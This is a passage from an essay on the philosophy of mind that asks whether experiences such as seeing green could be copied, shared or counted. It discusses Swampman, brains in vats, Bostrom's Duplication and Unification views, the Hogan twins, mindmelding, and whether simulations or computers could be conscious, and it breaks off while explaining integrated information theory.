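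Tye and another philosopher, William Lycan, reply that her memories would change along with her experience. She would remember the lamps at home as looking the way this one does now, so she would have nothing to contrast it with. Lycan adds that the change might be too gradual for anyone to detect. Bartlett objects that these replies explain why she might miss a change if one occurred, but give no reason to think that one did.

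Bartlett also imagines a traveller, Kay, whose surgically improved visual system lets her detect very gradual changes. If Kay says that tomatoes look different, a physical change in her body must have caused her to say it, and an internalist can use that change to explain the difference in her experience. Externalists therefore need the change to be impossible for any creature to notice, however good its eyesight or memory. Tye gave up the theory because it isn't clear what colour a person would see while the state is shifting from representing one colour to representing another.

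Block's trust in the person's judgement here may seem inconsistent with his reply to Chalmers, in which he allowed that someone with silicon chips in her brain could be badly wrong about what she sees. He could answer that surgeons replaced parts of that person's brain, whereas nobody has touched the traveller's. An externalist will say that this answer assumes that experience depends on the brain. Even so, the externalist claims that green turned into red for someone whose brain did nothing unusual, and needs some evidence for this besides the theory. Bartlett says that very few philosophers find the change plausible, even among externalists about thought.

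Dretske can agree with Block that the lamp still looks green, since moving to another planet doesn't change how the person's ancestors evolved. Tye later adopted a theory that combines covariation with history and also implies that the lamp still looks green. Inverted Earth is therefore evidence that experience doesn't depend on a person's present surroundings, but it leaves open whether experience depends on the past.

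### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined an exact physical copy of himself that has no past. In his 1987 passage, quoted in *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014), lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into the copy, Swampman. Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson denies that it recognises his friends, because it has never met them, and he doesn't see how it could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

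Davidson was writing about thought and meaning, but the same case can test theories of experience. Suppose lightning created an atom-for-atom replica of the person in front of the lamp. The replica presses the button and says that the lamp is green. But evolution didn't give its visual system a function, so on Dretske's theory its states don't represent anything, and it has no experience.

| Theory | The person, after years on Inverted Earth | Her swamp replica, facing a green lamp on Earth |
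|---|---|---|
| Internalism | Sees green | Sees green |
| Causal covariation | Sees red | Sees green, perhaps after some time among green things |
| Dretske's theory | Sees green | Sees nothing |

Many philosophers find Dretske's result very hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey in which Swampman was the main reason the author's colleagues gave for not basing mental content on evolution and learning. It also mentions that a creature without content might still have phenomenal states. That would be a sensible compromise, but Dretske can't accept it if he thinks all mental facts are representational.

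In a 1998 review summarised on PhilPeople, Block imagines that Swampman marries Swampwoman and they have a child, Swampchild. Reasonable people can disagree about whether Swampman's states represent anything, but Block expects them to agree that Swampchild experiences something when "words" go through its mind.

A theory that combines history with covariation could determine what a creature sees from its history if it has one, and from its present surroundings if it doesn't. The swamp replica would then see green on Earth. But suppose the replica appeared on Inverted Earth beside the person who had moved there, wearing the same lenses as her. The two would have identical brains and be looking at the same lamp, yet on this theory she would see green and the replica would eventually see red.

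Externalists can also accept that Swampman has no experience and say that our intuitions about such an unlikely accident are worthless. Dretske's view might still allow a deliberate copy to have experience. In *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing*, he compares thoughts in a head to words in a book, which get their meaning from something outside the book. The words on a photocopied page keep their meaning, but an ink spill that happened to form the same shapes would mean nothing. An engineer's copy would have its green state because the person had hers, and Dretske could say that the copy inherited the state's function along with its structure.

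In *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism*, Pautz (2014) thinks neither side will win by appealing to controversial intuitions about brains in vats and inversions. He argues that decades of research in psychophysics and neuroscience support a brain-based theory. One relevant finding is that people differ in which wavelength looks purely green to them. The 50 people tested belonged to the same species and looked at the same kinds of light, so neither evolution nor the light easily explains why they differed, but differences in their eyes and brains might. Externalists could say that most of them were slightly wrong about the light, or that each detected a slightly different property of it.

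The colour olo is another difficult case for externalism. People saw it the first time a laser stimulated the right cones, although nothing in their surroundings or their ancestors' had ever produced it. An externalist can reply that olo represents a blue-green more saturated than anything real. That reply works if the brain can combine hues and degrees of saturation in new ways, but then the experience depends largely on the brain. The evidence favours internalism about surroundings and history, though it doesn't establish whether the brain is enough without the rest of the body.

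### The brain in a vat

Block thinks that nothing outside the brain is part of what makes an experience the way it is. On his view, the experience would occur if the right brain state came about, even through particles coming together by chance. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger similarly holds that a brain kept alive in a vat and given the right stimulation could have exactly the experience that a reader of his book is having. Zuboff's scientists assumed the same about the brain in their bath.

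Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, ask what engineers would have to build to keep a brain alive in a vat. They would need a fluid-filled container to support the brain and remove its waste, a pump, and a blood substitute with the right levels of oxygen, glucose and many other substances. Neurons need more blood within moments of becoming active, and much of the brain's activity starts within the brain, so nobody could programme the supply in advance. The brain would have to regulate its own life support, as it helps to regulate a body.

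The engineers would then have to stimulate the optic nerve as the eyes normally do. When the person looks from the lamp to the button, her brain sends commands to her eye muscles and gets back signals that match the movement. A computer would have to work out the right signals for whatever the brain did next. Dennett argued that there are far too many possibilities to calculate or store. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the only practical solution is probably to give the brain real sense organs and limbs that it can control.

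By this stage, the vat is a self-regulating system that senses the world and acts in it, so Thompson and Cosmelli call it a surrogate body. The thought experiment was meant to remove the body and keep the brain the same, which they argue can't be done. In their view, consciousness is something a whole organism does. A stomach outside the body isn't digesting, even if it goes through the same internal states, and they say a disembodied brain isn't experiencing anything either.

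Thompson and Cosmelli's argument is more convincing as an account of what keeps a brain working than of what determines how an experience feels, such as how green looks. They admit that the brain's state might completely determine the experience even if nobody could separate the brain from a body. An internalist can then say that the pumps and limbs matter only because they keep the brain in the right state. A surrogate body also needn't resemble a human one, since Thompson and Cosmelli require only that it work like a body, whatever its material.

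Many of the engineering problems also get worse the longer the copy has to run. A copy that has to see green for one second needs only one second of input, rather than a lifetime of input that responds suitably to everything its brain might do. If a brain stayed conscious for even a second after its blood supply stopped, its experience during that second wouldn't depend on what the heart was doing then.

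People can see colours in dreams while lying still in the dark with their eyes closed. This is evidence against the philosopher Alva Noë's view that perceptual experience consists in skilfully exploring the world, unless dreaming is very different from perceiving. Neurosurgical patients have also seen colours when an electrode stimulated their visual cortex. People with phantom limb pain feel pain in a limb they no longer have, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz uses this to argue that experience depends only on the brain.

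Thompson and Cosmelli reply that the people in such experiments are already conscious. Changing activity in the visual cortex may change what they see, but it doesn't explain why they are conscious at all, and being conscious could still require a living body. Dreamers and surgical patients have living bodies too. These cases therefore support the view that the body may help to keep a person conscious, while activity in her brain determines whether she sees green or red.

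Andy Clark gives a further reason to look for the mechanism of experience inside the skull. He suggests that experience may depend on neurons firing together to within a millisecond, and that the rest of the body is too slow to take part. Hanna reports that Clark therefore counts the body as a cause and support of experience but not as part of its mechanism. Thompson and Cosmelli object that light passes through the lens of the eye much faster than the brain can build up coordinated activity. They also point out that fast brain processes could be necessary for experience without being sufficient.

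### How much of the mind belongs to one taste

Even if engineers need to copy only the brain, they have to decide how much of it to copy. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) imagines two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the taste of Maxwell House coffee constant. Both loved the coffee when they started, and neither likes it now. Chase says it tastes the same, but he has become a more sophisticated coffee drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says he would still love the old taste, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds or his brain, and he no longer gets it.

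Either man could be wrong. The taste may have changed for Chase too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn may be misremembering the old taste, much as adults who revisit a childhood classroom find the desks smaller than they remember. Or the taste and the standards may both have changed a little.

Dennett accepts that tests could help in extreme cases. If Chase couldn't recognise a coffee he had drunk a few minutes earlier, nobody would trust his memory of one from six years ago. A physiologist might find damage near Sanborn's taste buds. But what a man says about a coffee depends on both how it tastes to him and how he reacts to that taste, so a small change in one can look just like a small change in the other.

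Knowing more about the brain might not settle whether an experience has changed. Dennett imagines that surgeons cross the taste nerves of a man named Chase so that sugar tastes salty, and that he gradually adapts until he passes every test. Physiologists find that the adjustment happened where his brain compares present tastes with remembered ones. Sugar may still taste salty to him while he misremembers how it used to taste, or the comparison may happen before the taste arises, so that sugar tastes sweet again. Dennett argues that neither Chase nor the physiologists could tell which.

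Chase's wife thinks the question is silly, because adding dislike to an experience changes the experience. If she is right, copying a single taste into another mind could be very difficult. Suppose engineers recorded the activity in the taste areas of Chase's brain on his first day at work and reproduced it in a woman who has only ever drunk tea. She might find the taste of the coffee harsh and strange, though he found it delicious. To give her his experience, they would also have to copy his enjoyment, and perhaps the memories of other coffees that made this one seem so good.

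Holism about experience is the view that what one part of an experience is like depends on the rest. An extreme form implies that the green lamp looks different to the person whenever she is in a different mood or has a new memory, so she has almost certainly never seen the same green twice. That is hard to believe, and it would make it impossible to reproduce an experience even within one brain. A more moderate holist could say that liking affects how something tastes but not how a lamp looks.

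Many philosophers think sensory character can be separated from people's reactions to it. Sydney Shoemaker describes qualia as the features that make experiences alike or different in quality. Two people's taste experiences could presumably be alike in this way even if only one of them enjoyed the taste. Block treats the brain activity that distinguishes one experience from another as separate from the background that allows a person to be conscious at all. If the activity for a taste doesn't include the activity for liking it, engineers could put the taste into a mind with different preferences.

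Dennett would answer that Chase hasn't separated the taste from his reactions to it, because his judgement that the taste has stayed the same is itself a reaction. Dennett also denies that the taste is a property separate from such reactions. His examples are good evidence that people can't always tell what has changed, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about what has changed. The thirty colour patches showed that experiences can differ even when a person judges each to be the same as the last.

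How much else the engineers need to copy probably depends on the experience. It seems possible to become bored with a green lamp without its looking any less green. It is much harder to say what would be left of a pain if the person didn't mind it at all, and the taste of coffee is probably somewhere in between. The look of green may therefore be one of the easier experiences to copy into another mind, if the aim is to reproduce only the colour. Reproducing everything the person experienced during that second would also mean copying her boredom and the feeling of the button under her finger.

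## If the copying succeeded, would there be one experience or two?

Suppose the copying succeeds, and the person and her copy each sit in front of a green lamp with their brains in exactly the same state. The lamp looks the same to both. Each brain might have its own experience of green, or the two might together produce a single experience.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He argues that the choice between them is more than a matter of words because it affects what people ought to do and what they can learn from observation. He uses both points to argue for Duplication.

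### Copying a brain in pain

Suppose someone is deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Duplication is true, the copy would add a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to make it. If Unification is true, it would add none, so a person who cares only about how much pain there is would have no reason to object. Unification also implies that torturing someone would do no harm if a brain in the same state as theirs already existed elsewhere, which Bostrom finds very implausible.

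Bostrom cites cosmological evidence that the universe is probably infinite. Random processes have a tiny chance of producing a human brain in any given state, so in an infinite universe every possible brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. If Unification is also true, every possible pain and pleasure would already exist, and nobody could add to them or prevent them.

Unification would also make it hard to learn from measurements. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a faulty reading of 3.1, perhaps one for every million who read 2.7. Someone who reads 2.7 can reasonably assume that she is in the majority. On Unification, though, experiences that are exactly alike count only once. There are presumably as many possible ways of experiencing a reading of 3.1 as of 2.7, and each occurs exactly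 once, so experiences of the correct reading no longer outnumber experiences of the faulty one. The evidence for an infinite universe also comes from measurements, so a believer in Unification who relies on that evidence may be undermining her own reasons.

### The case for Unification

Zuboff, who wrote the story of the scattered brain, was the only philosopher Bostrom found who had explicitly defended Unification. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical signals. Surgeons swap small matching parts of the brains, one pair at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you start as the brain on the left, no single swap moves you to the right, yet you end up there. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two experiences throughout, one at each end of the table, whether the brains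 changed places or only exchanged their matter.

A better argument for Unification starts from the idea that an experience is nothing more than what it is like to have it. You can't tell from how green looks which brain is producing the experience. If how green looks depends only on the brain's organisation, not its material or location, then the two brains have everything relevant in common. Two brains in the same state may therefore contain only one experience, just as two copies of a novel contain only one story.

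But an experience seems more like a performance than a story, because it begins, lasts for a second and ends. Two orchestras that play the same symphony at the same time give two performances, even if nobody could tell the recordings apart. Unification also has the odd implication that if the person's brain on Tuesday exactly repeated its state from Monday, she would have no new experience on Tuesday, even though she was awake and the lamp was on.

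A defender of Unification could still answer the argument about pain by saying that copying the brain might be wrong because it puts a second person in pain, even if the two people share one experience. Similarly, an astronomer weighing evidence could count observers instead of experiences. These replies answer Bostrom's arguments, but they leave the two sides very little to disagree about. Bostrom gave the question content by pointing to its consequences for ethics and evidence, and this version of Unification has almost the same consequences as Duplication. Duplication is the simpler view, and this version of Unification is at most another way of describing it.

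### Splitting one computer into two

Bostrom next asks at what point one experience becomes two. For simplicity, he assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines engineers gradually splitting such a computer in half.

1. Current flows along a copper wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a flat surface running lengthwise through the wire. No current happens to cross it.
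3. Engineers insert a thin sheet of insulation where the imaginary surface was.
4. They cut through the insulation and move the two halves far apart, adjusting the power so that each half has the original current and voltage.

The engineers do the same to every other wire, memory register and logic gate, and end up with two computers running the same program. If Duplication is true, there was one experience at the start and there are two at the end. Imagining a surface can't have created the second experience, and it seems that moving apart two halves that were already insulated can't have either, so Bostrom concludes that the insulation created it.

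But no current was crossing the wire, so the insulation changed only what would have happened under other conditions. Before step 3, if the upper half had been blocked, current would have flowed around the blockage through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would have responded separately. The number of experiences therefore seems to depend on counterfactuals, just as the computation did when Gidon and colleagues attached a clamp that injected no current.

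This is awkward for anyone who thinks that only actual causes matter. On that view, the second experience can't have appeared at step 3. Either distance created it at step 4, or both halves of the wire supported experiences from the start. If halves can do that, it is hard to see why thirds or quarters couldn't, and one computer with thick wires might have very many identical experiences.

The engineers could also insulate the two halves from each other for only 15 minutes of a 60-minute run. There would then be two streams of experience for those 15 minutes and one for the other 45. They could also double only some of the circuits. Doubling one logic gate would add no experience, because a gate is too simple to have one. On Bostrom's view, doubling the circuits for colour would add a second experience of green only if those circuits could have produced one on their own. In all these cases,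 each part of the experience exists either once or twice, so the count is still a whole number.

### A fraction of an experience

It is harder to defend the view that experiences come only in whole numbers when the insulation is unreliable. Suppose that at every moment each piece of insulation lets a signal through with probability P. If P is 1, there is one computer, and if P is 0, there are two. If P is between 0 and 1, signals normally cross all the time, but on an extremely lucky run none might cross, and the halves would behave as if the insulation were perfect. Bostrom asks whether such a run could produce, say, 1.78 experiences.

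A single computer raises the same problem, so rejecting Duplication doesn't avoid it. Suppose each of its logic gates gives the right output 99% of the time. A program with 1,000 gate operations would run without an error about once in 23,000 attempts, since 0.99<sup>1000</sup> is about 0.00004. On such a run, the computer goes through the same states as a reliable one, but it isn't clear that it has the same experience.

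Bostrom thinks the answer depends on why the gates are unreliable. A gate might contain a reliable mechanism that a chance device sometimes switches off. If the device never switched the mechanism off during the run, the computer really ran the program. If it did, and the random outputs happened to be right, the computer only mimicked the program.

The difficult case is a gate with no reliable mechanism inside it, only a 99% tendency to give the right output. In a series of computers, this tendency could fall gradually from 100%, where the computer runs the program, to 50%, where every output is random and it doesn't. All the gates become unreliable together, so no part of the experience should disappear before the rest, but it would be strange if the whole experience vanished at a precise point such as 73%. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls gradually while its character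 stays the same. A computer somewhere in the series might have 0.85 of an experience of green that is as vivid as a full one.

Bostrom explains fractional amounts of pain by comparing one person in pain with two. If a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, there is less pain in the same sense as when one person has it instead of two. Ten computers with 0.3 units each would contain as much pain as three ordinary sufferers, so the amount of pain would give someone who could help only one group no reason to prefer either.

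Bostrom gives no rule for calculating the numbers. If r is the reliability of each gate, one simple rule would be 2r − 1, which gives 1 for perfect gates and 0 for coin tosses. Gates that are 99% reliable would then produce 0.98 of an experience. Another rule would multiply together the reliabilities of all 1,000 operations, which gives 0.00004 for the same gates. The thought experiment gives no reason to prefer either rule. But because human neurons are very noisy, the second would have the absurd result that people have almost no experience, unless the noise is part of the computation that matters.

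The comparison with two sufferers also has a weakness. Two people in pain both want it to stop, but one computer with 0.3 units of pain wants it to stop just as badly as if it had a full unit. A fraction makes sense as a measure of how well a machine runs a program, but it is harder to accept that a pain matters less when it feels just as bad.

There may also be no definite answer to how many experiences the unreliable computer has. Bostrom thinks fractions could then replace the ordinary concept with a more precise one. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) discuss similar possibilities for conscious subjects, such as 7/8 of a subject, or a number indeterminate between one and seventeen. They argue that on many naturalistic views, the processes behind consciousness are too complex for subjects always to come in definite whole numbers. Vertebrate subjects may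 do so only because of how vertebrate bodies happen to work.

Bostrom also uses fractional quantities of experience against Chalmers's fading qualia argument. Chalmers argues that if Joe, the half-silicon person, had faded experience, he would be badly wrong about it. But if only the quantity of his experience had fallen, the lamp would still look vividly green to him and he would be right. This is a gap in the argument, but Joe's chips are perfectly reliable, so an opponent of Chalmers would need some other reason to think that silicon reduces the quantity.

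### The Hogan twins

If Duplication is true, the person and a separate copy of her can't share one experience; they can only have two of the same type. Two brains might still share one experience if something joined them, much like Bostrom's wire-splitting in reverse. A pair of conjoined twins may be a real example.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan were born in October 2006, joined at the head. Their doctors decided that separating them would be too dangerous, according to the review *Craniopagus*. The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* reports that brain images show a thin line of tissue between the two brains, which their neurosurgeon named a thalamic bridge. The bridge links one girl's thalamus to the other's, and the thalamus passes signals from every sense except smell to the cortex.

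The twins can apparently respond to signals from each other's bodies. *A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) reports that Tatiana can say what Krista's eyes are seeing while her own eyes are covered, and that Krista can say what one of Tatiana's eyes is seeing. Each can tell where someone is touching the other. When an interviewer asked which of them had a headache, Tatiana answered that both did. After Tatiana landed badly in a sledging accident, Krista said she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her. The twins also say they talk to each other in their heads.

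Very little of this evidence comes from controlled tests. Cochrane, a philosopher, worked mainly from television documentaries and newspaper articles, and in 2020 he knew of no thorough first-hand report in a scientific journal. Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, mentions an unpublished study from when the twins were two, in which a light flashed into one girl's eyes produced responses in both girls' visual cortex. Most of the rest is informal. In one video, the twins' mother covers Krista's eyes and holds a toy pony in front of Tatiana, and Krista says "pony". Their neurologist once held a red crayon in front of Tatiana and a purple one in front of Krista. Tatiana called hers blue and Krista called hers red, and their grandmother suggested that they had swapped colours.

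These observations are striking, but a parent who knows the answer can unintentionally give it away, and young children often get colours wrong. A better test would use many objects in random order and a questioner who couldn't see them. The published accounts also disagree about a favourite example. Salisbury, following the New York Times article, reports that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, whereas Cochrane, following a later documentary, reports the reverse. The twins' tastes may have changed, or someone may have confused one twin with the other.

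### One pain or two?

Even if every report is accurate, it doesn't follow that the twins share any experiences. One of the three possibilities Cochrane considers is that they have a single, completely unified consciousness. He thinks this is unlikely, because each has her own personality and can control some limbs that the other can't. One can also sleep while the other is awake.

The twins might instead have separate minds that overlap, so that a touch on Krista's cheek produces one sensation that belongs to both girls. Each would have it alongside other experiences that only she has. Cochrane compares this to a note heard in two different chords. If the twins shared an experience of the note D, one might hear it with an F sharp and the other with an F natural. The chords would sound different, but the D would contribute the same thing to each.

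Sharing of this kind would break a rule that seems obvious in ordinary minds, which Schwitzgebel's *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable* (2024) calls the transitivity of unity: if experiences A and B belong to one subject's consciousness at a given moment, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. Suppose B is the shared touch, A is Krista's feeling of moving her own arm, and C is Tatiana's feeling of moving hers. A occurs together with B, and B with C, but nobody has A and C together.

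The remaining possibility is that each twin has a matching experience of her own, which Cochrane calls divergence. The signals from Krista's cheek might split at the bridge and become conscious separately in each brain. Or Krista might have the sensation first, and signals from her brain might then produce a replica in Tatiana's.

Cochrane argues that no practical test can decide between sharing and divergence. Even if the twins' descriptions matched closely, one girl could have an excellent replica of the other's sensation. Different descriptions wouldn't rule out sharing, since one twin could attend to a shared sensation more closely than the other. If their brains responded at clearly different times, divergence would be more likely, but simultaneous activity could be one process or two. If both girls reported seeing motion while only one girl's motion area was active, that would suggest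 sharing, but a sceptic could say that the experience also requires activity elsewhere, and that each girl has her own.

In principle, researchers could try to change what the sensation was like for one twin without changing it for the other. If they succeeded, there would have to be two sensations. But they would need to be sure they had changed the sensation itself and not that twin's attention or her ability to describe it. Nobody can control a brain that precisely, and the attempt would be far too invasive.

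Cochrane relies on a general principle about where the brain processes the content of an experience. He uses pain in his argument because the brain processes much of it at or before the thalamus.

1. There is no single place in the brain where all the contents of consciousness come together. Each aspect of an experience occurs where the brain processes that aspect.
2. When Krista hurts her arm, her brain processes some aspects of the pain before any signal crosses the bridge.
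3. Tatiana's brain draws on this processing, and probably doesn't make another copy of it. Evolution tends to reuse what already exists, and copying everything again at each stage would be wasteful.
4. So when both girls feel the pain, some aspects of it occur in one place and belong to both of them.

Some theories of consciousness imply that this processing isn't conscious until it interacts with other parts of the brain. The twins don't share those parts, so each might have her own experience. Cochrane answers that whatever makes a pain conscious may lie outside the pain itself. Each twin could have a separate process that makes her aware of the pain, while both are aware of the same pain. He admits that this answer fails if being conscious is just a matter of making information available throughout one brain.

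The argument is weakest where it moves from shared processing to a shared experience. Two people who look through the same telescope share an early stage in seeing a star, but nobody thinks they share the experience. Cochrane would rightly say that the telescope isn't part of either brain, but he leaves open whether the retina is part of the basis of visual experience, so his principle doesn't establish where mere causes end and experience begins. The thalamus could therefore be a common source of two separate pains. He also has to assume that the bridge gives Tatiana access to Krista's processing, not just the results, and nobody has published the anatomy in enough detail to check.

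Salisbury doubts that there is a fact to discover. She thinks people can count experiences in whatever way suits their purpose, and that knowing more about the twins' brains might leave several reasonable ways of counting. She may be right about the twins, whose brains are partly joined and partly separate. Her view is harder to accept for two brains in different buildings, because whether copying a brain in agony doubled the suffering would then depend on which way of counting suited our purpose.

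### Connecting one person's vision to another's mind

Hirstein (2008), in *Mindmelding*, proposes a more deliberate way of sharing an experience. He wants to answer the argument that conscious states can't be physical, because all conscious states are private and no physical state is. By "private", he means that only one person can ever experience the state directly. He thinks conscious states are private only because of how brains are normally connected.

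His proposal depends on a division of labour in the brain. He thinks conscious perceptions occur mainly in the temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back and sides, while executive processes occur in the prefrontal lobes, at the front. In his view, these executive processes direct attention, make decisions and produce the sense of being someone who is having the perceptions. As evidence that conscious perception can occur without them, he describes patients with damage to a frontal area who seem awake but don't respond to anything. Those who recover say that they saw and understood what was happening but had no impulse to act.

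Bundles of nerve fibres connect the prefrontal lobes to the temporal lobes. Hirstein imagines surgeons cutting these bundles in one person, Ben, and connecting his prefrontal lobes to the temporal lobes of another, Ann. They match each fibre with its nearest equivalent and add the links through the thalamus that may be needed to unite everything in one experience. After a period of adjustment, Ben should be directly aware of Ann's perceptions. As far as Hirstein knew in 2008, nobody had tried this on humans or animals.

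Hirstein suggests that Ben might then say of the other person that "what he calls 'red' is actually green". This wouldn't be reliable evidence of an inverted spectrum, because it depends on how the surgeons connected the fibres. If they crossed the ones that carry signals for red and green, Ben could say the same thing even if he and Ann had always experienced colours alike. To avoid this, the surgeons would have to know which fibres correspond in two differently wired brains. During the period of adjustment, Ben might also learn to call Ann's tomatoes red, whatever they looked like to him. And if remembering a colour uses the same brain areas as seeing it, cutting the fibres would also have removed the memories he needs for the comparison.

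### What a joined brain could prove

Suppose surgeons connect Ben's brain to Ann's, then put a green lamp where only Ann can see it. Ben says the lamp is green. What this proves about the privacy of experience depends on how he came to say it.

The connection may only have passed on information. Ben might know that the lamp is green without seeing any colour, as he would if Ann had told him. Or he might see it through her eyes, which Hirstein thinks would happen if surgeons connected her optic nerves to his visual system. But his own brain would then determine how the green looked, so Ann's experience would be as private as before, and her green might still look like his red. Cochrane suggests asking the Hogan twins to agree silently on a number from one to a thousand and say it at the same time. If they succeeded repeatedly, and nobody could explain it by subtle movements, this would show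 that information passes between them, but not that they share an experience.

Ben might instead have an experience of his own that is just like Ann's. He would then know what seeing the lamp is like for her, though only she would have her particular experience of it. But he would need a reason to believe the two matched. Hirstein points out that if Ben had only a copy and they disagreed about it, Ann's word should count for much more, because she has the original. So even with the connection, researchers would need a theory of what makes two people's experiences alike, just as they would for a copy in a separate brain.

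If Ann and Ben had a single experience between them, at least one conscious state would not be private, and the argument that Hirstein attacks would fail. Ann's green could not differ from Ben's, because there would be only one experience of green. But green lamps might still look different to Ben when he sees them normally, through his own visual areas. To find out, he might look at one lamp himself while sharing Ann's experience of another, and compare the two. But his judgement would depend on the signals that reached the rest of his brain, which is the reason Schwitzgebel gave for distrusting Joe.

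A shared experience also wouldn't make the rest of Ann's mind available to Ben. *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* (2022) argues that even if the Hogan twins share mental states, a person's access to her own mind still differs from her access to someone else's. Ben could share Ann's experience of the lamp's green without knowing that she was bored with it.

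## Could a digital computer have an experience that you have had?

Whether a machine could see the lamp as the person does depends on what kind of machine it is. Engineers might build hardware with an artificial part for each of her neurons and connect the parts as the neurons are connected. They might instead write a brain emulation, a program that calculates what each of her neurons would do, and run it on an ordinary computer. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has much less in common with her. Its developers trained a network to predict text, adjusting an enormous number of internal settings to improve its predictions, and didn't model it on anyone's brain.

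The table compares each machine with the person, assuming that the artificial neurons and the emulation work perfectly.

| What the machine shares with her | Artificial neurons | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, for every history of inputs | Yes | Yes, if it has a suitable body | No |
| Computation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-grained functional organisation | Yes | Disputed | No |
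| Similarity structure | Yes, judging by its reports | Yes, judging by its reports | Roughly, in some models' colour judgements |
| Physical state | No | No | No |
| Body, surroundings and past | Can keep her body | Only if engineers supply or simulate them | No |

Block and others doubt that artificial neurons would be enough, and their doubts apply to the emulation too. The emulation also has a separate problem, because it isn't clear that a computer running a program has the brain's organisation at all.

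### Simulated storms and simulated brains

John Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave them wet. He saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to have a mind. Kanai and Ma similarly note that a simulated furnace doesn't heat the room and a simulated stomach doesn't digest lunch.

Chalmers replies that a simulation shares some properties with the thing it simulates but not others. A simulated storm isn't wet, because wetness depends on what a thing is made of. Other properties depend only on how a system's parts are organised, and a simulation that preserves the organisation preserves them too. For example, a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really adds. If experience also depends only on organisation, as Chalmers's replacement arguments suggest, a simulated brain would really see green.

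Kanai and Ma add that simulated water can do much of what water does within its simulated world. A simulated body floats in it and simulated salt dissolves in it, so they think it is a mistake to look for wetness in the computer. This comparison doesn't help much with experience, because nobody doubts that a simulated person could see green according to the simulation, and the open question is whether anyone would actually see it.

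Searle assumes in his example that experience is more like wetness than like addition, so the example can't show that an emulation would experience nothing. Chalmers's reply depends just as much on his other arguments. Kanai and Ma conclude only that anyone who denies that an emulation is conscious should identify the part of the brain's organisation that the emulation lacks.

Searle also argued more generally that running a program could not be enough for a mind. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules for manipulating the symbols. People outside think he is fluent, but he doesn't understand a word. Loginov and colleagues summarise the reasoning as follows.

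1. Programs consist only of rules for manipulating symbols.
2. Such rules aren't enough for meaning.
3. Understanding involves meaning.
4. So programs aren't enough for understanding.

Chalmers objects that a program is an abstract description, like a recipe. A cake can be crumbly even though its recipe isn't, and a computer running a program can likewise have properties that the program lacks. Loginov and colleagues think this arguably misses the point, because the man in the Chinese room is already running the program.

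Another common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still understand nothing. Loginov and colleagues test his answer by imagining a tiny demon that runs between the neurons of a Chinese speaker, carrying the signals that chemicals normally carry. The speaker would still understand Chinese, and nobody would look for her understanding in the demon. They add that Searle could object that she still sees and acts in the world, whereas the man only receives symbols. Still, the example makes it hard to infer what a whole system understands from what one part understands. Similarly, a computer's processor chip presumably doesn't see green, but the emulation it runs still might.

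### Does the computer have the brain's organisation?

Gidon and colleagues used a ring of five simulated neurons for their clamp. Neuron *d* receives signals from *a*, *b* and *c*. The computer's memory cells hold a number for each neuron's voltage, and the processor keeps updating the numbers. If an engineer raised the number for *a* enough to make *a* fire, the number for *d* would soon change too, much as a real neuron would respond to its neighbour.

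But no wire runs from the memory cells for *a* to those for *d*. The processor fetches one number, does some arithmetic and stores another, and it can use the same circuits for every pair of neurons. Chalmers thinks the computer still has the right organisation, because the states of its memory cells depend on one another in the right way. A critic can answer that this organisation exists only in the program, and that the computer's physical parts are organised quite differently.

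Kanai and Ma's account could support either answer. They count a machine's memory cells as real causal divisions if an engineer can change them with the right effects, but they don't claim that any existing digital system has the organisation that consciousness requires.

### How integrated information theory describes a system

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) think a digital computer lacks the physical integration needed for experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004, and it requires a system's parts to be integrated physically, not just functionally. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* distinguishes IIT from both computational functionalism and biological naturalism, since the properties IIT requires are neither computational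 nor especially biological.

An analysis starts with units that can be in different states, such as neurons or logic gates. Suppose a system has two units, A and B, and each is on or off. In one version, each unit copies the other's state at every step. In a second version, each unit keeps its own state. A researcher puts both versions into every possible state and records which state comes next.

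| State now | Next state if each copies the other | Next state if each keeps its own |
|---|---|---|
| A off, B off | A off, B off | A off, B off |
| A on, B off | A off, B on | A on, B off |
| A off, B on | A on, B off | A off, B on |
| A on, B on | A on, B on | A on, B on |

Real neurons are less predictable, so the researcher would record a **transition probability** for each possible next state. The full table includes states that the system might never enter on its own, so under IIT, as under computational functionalism, experience depends partly on counterfactuals.

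**Integrated information** measures how much the system does as a whole beyond what its parts would do separately. If A is on and B is off in the pair that copy each other, the next state is certain to be A off and B on. If we cut the connection from A to B and let a coin toss decide B's next state, the same result has a probability of only ½, so the cut makes a difference of log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. If each unit instead keeps its own state, the pair is two separate systems, so cutting between them changes nothing and the difference is log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ 1) = 0 bits.

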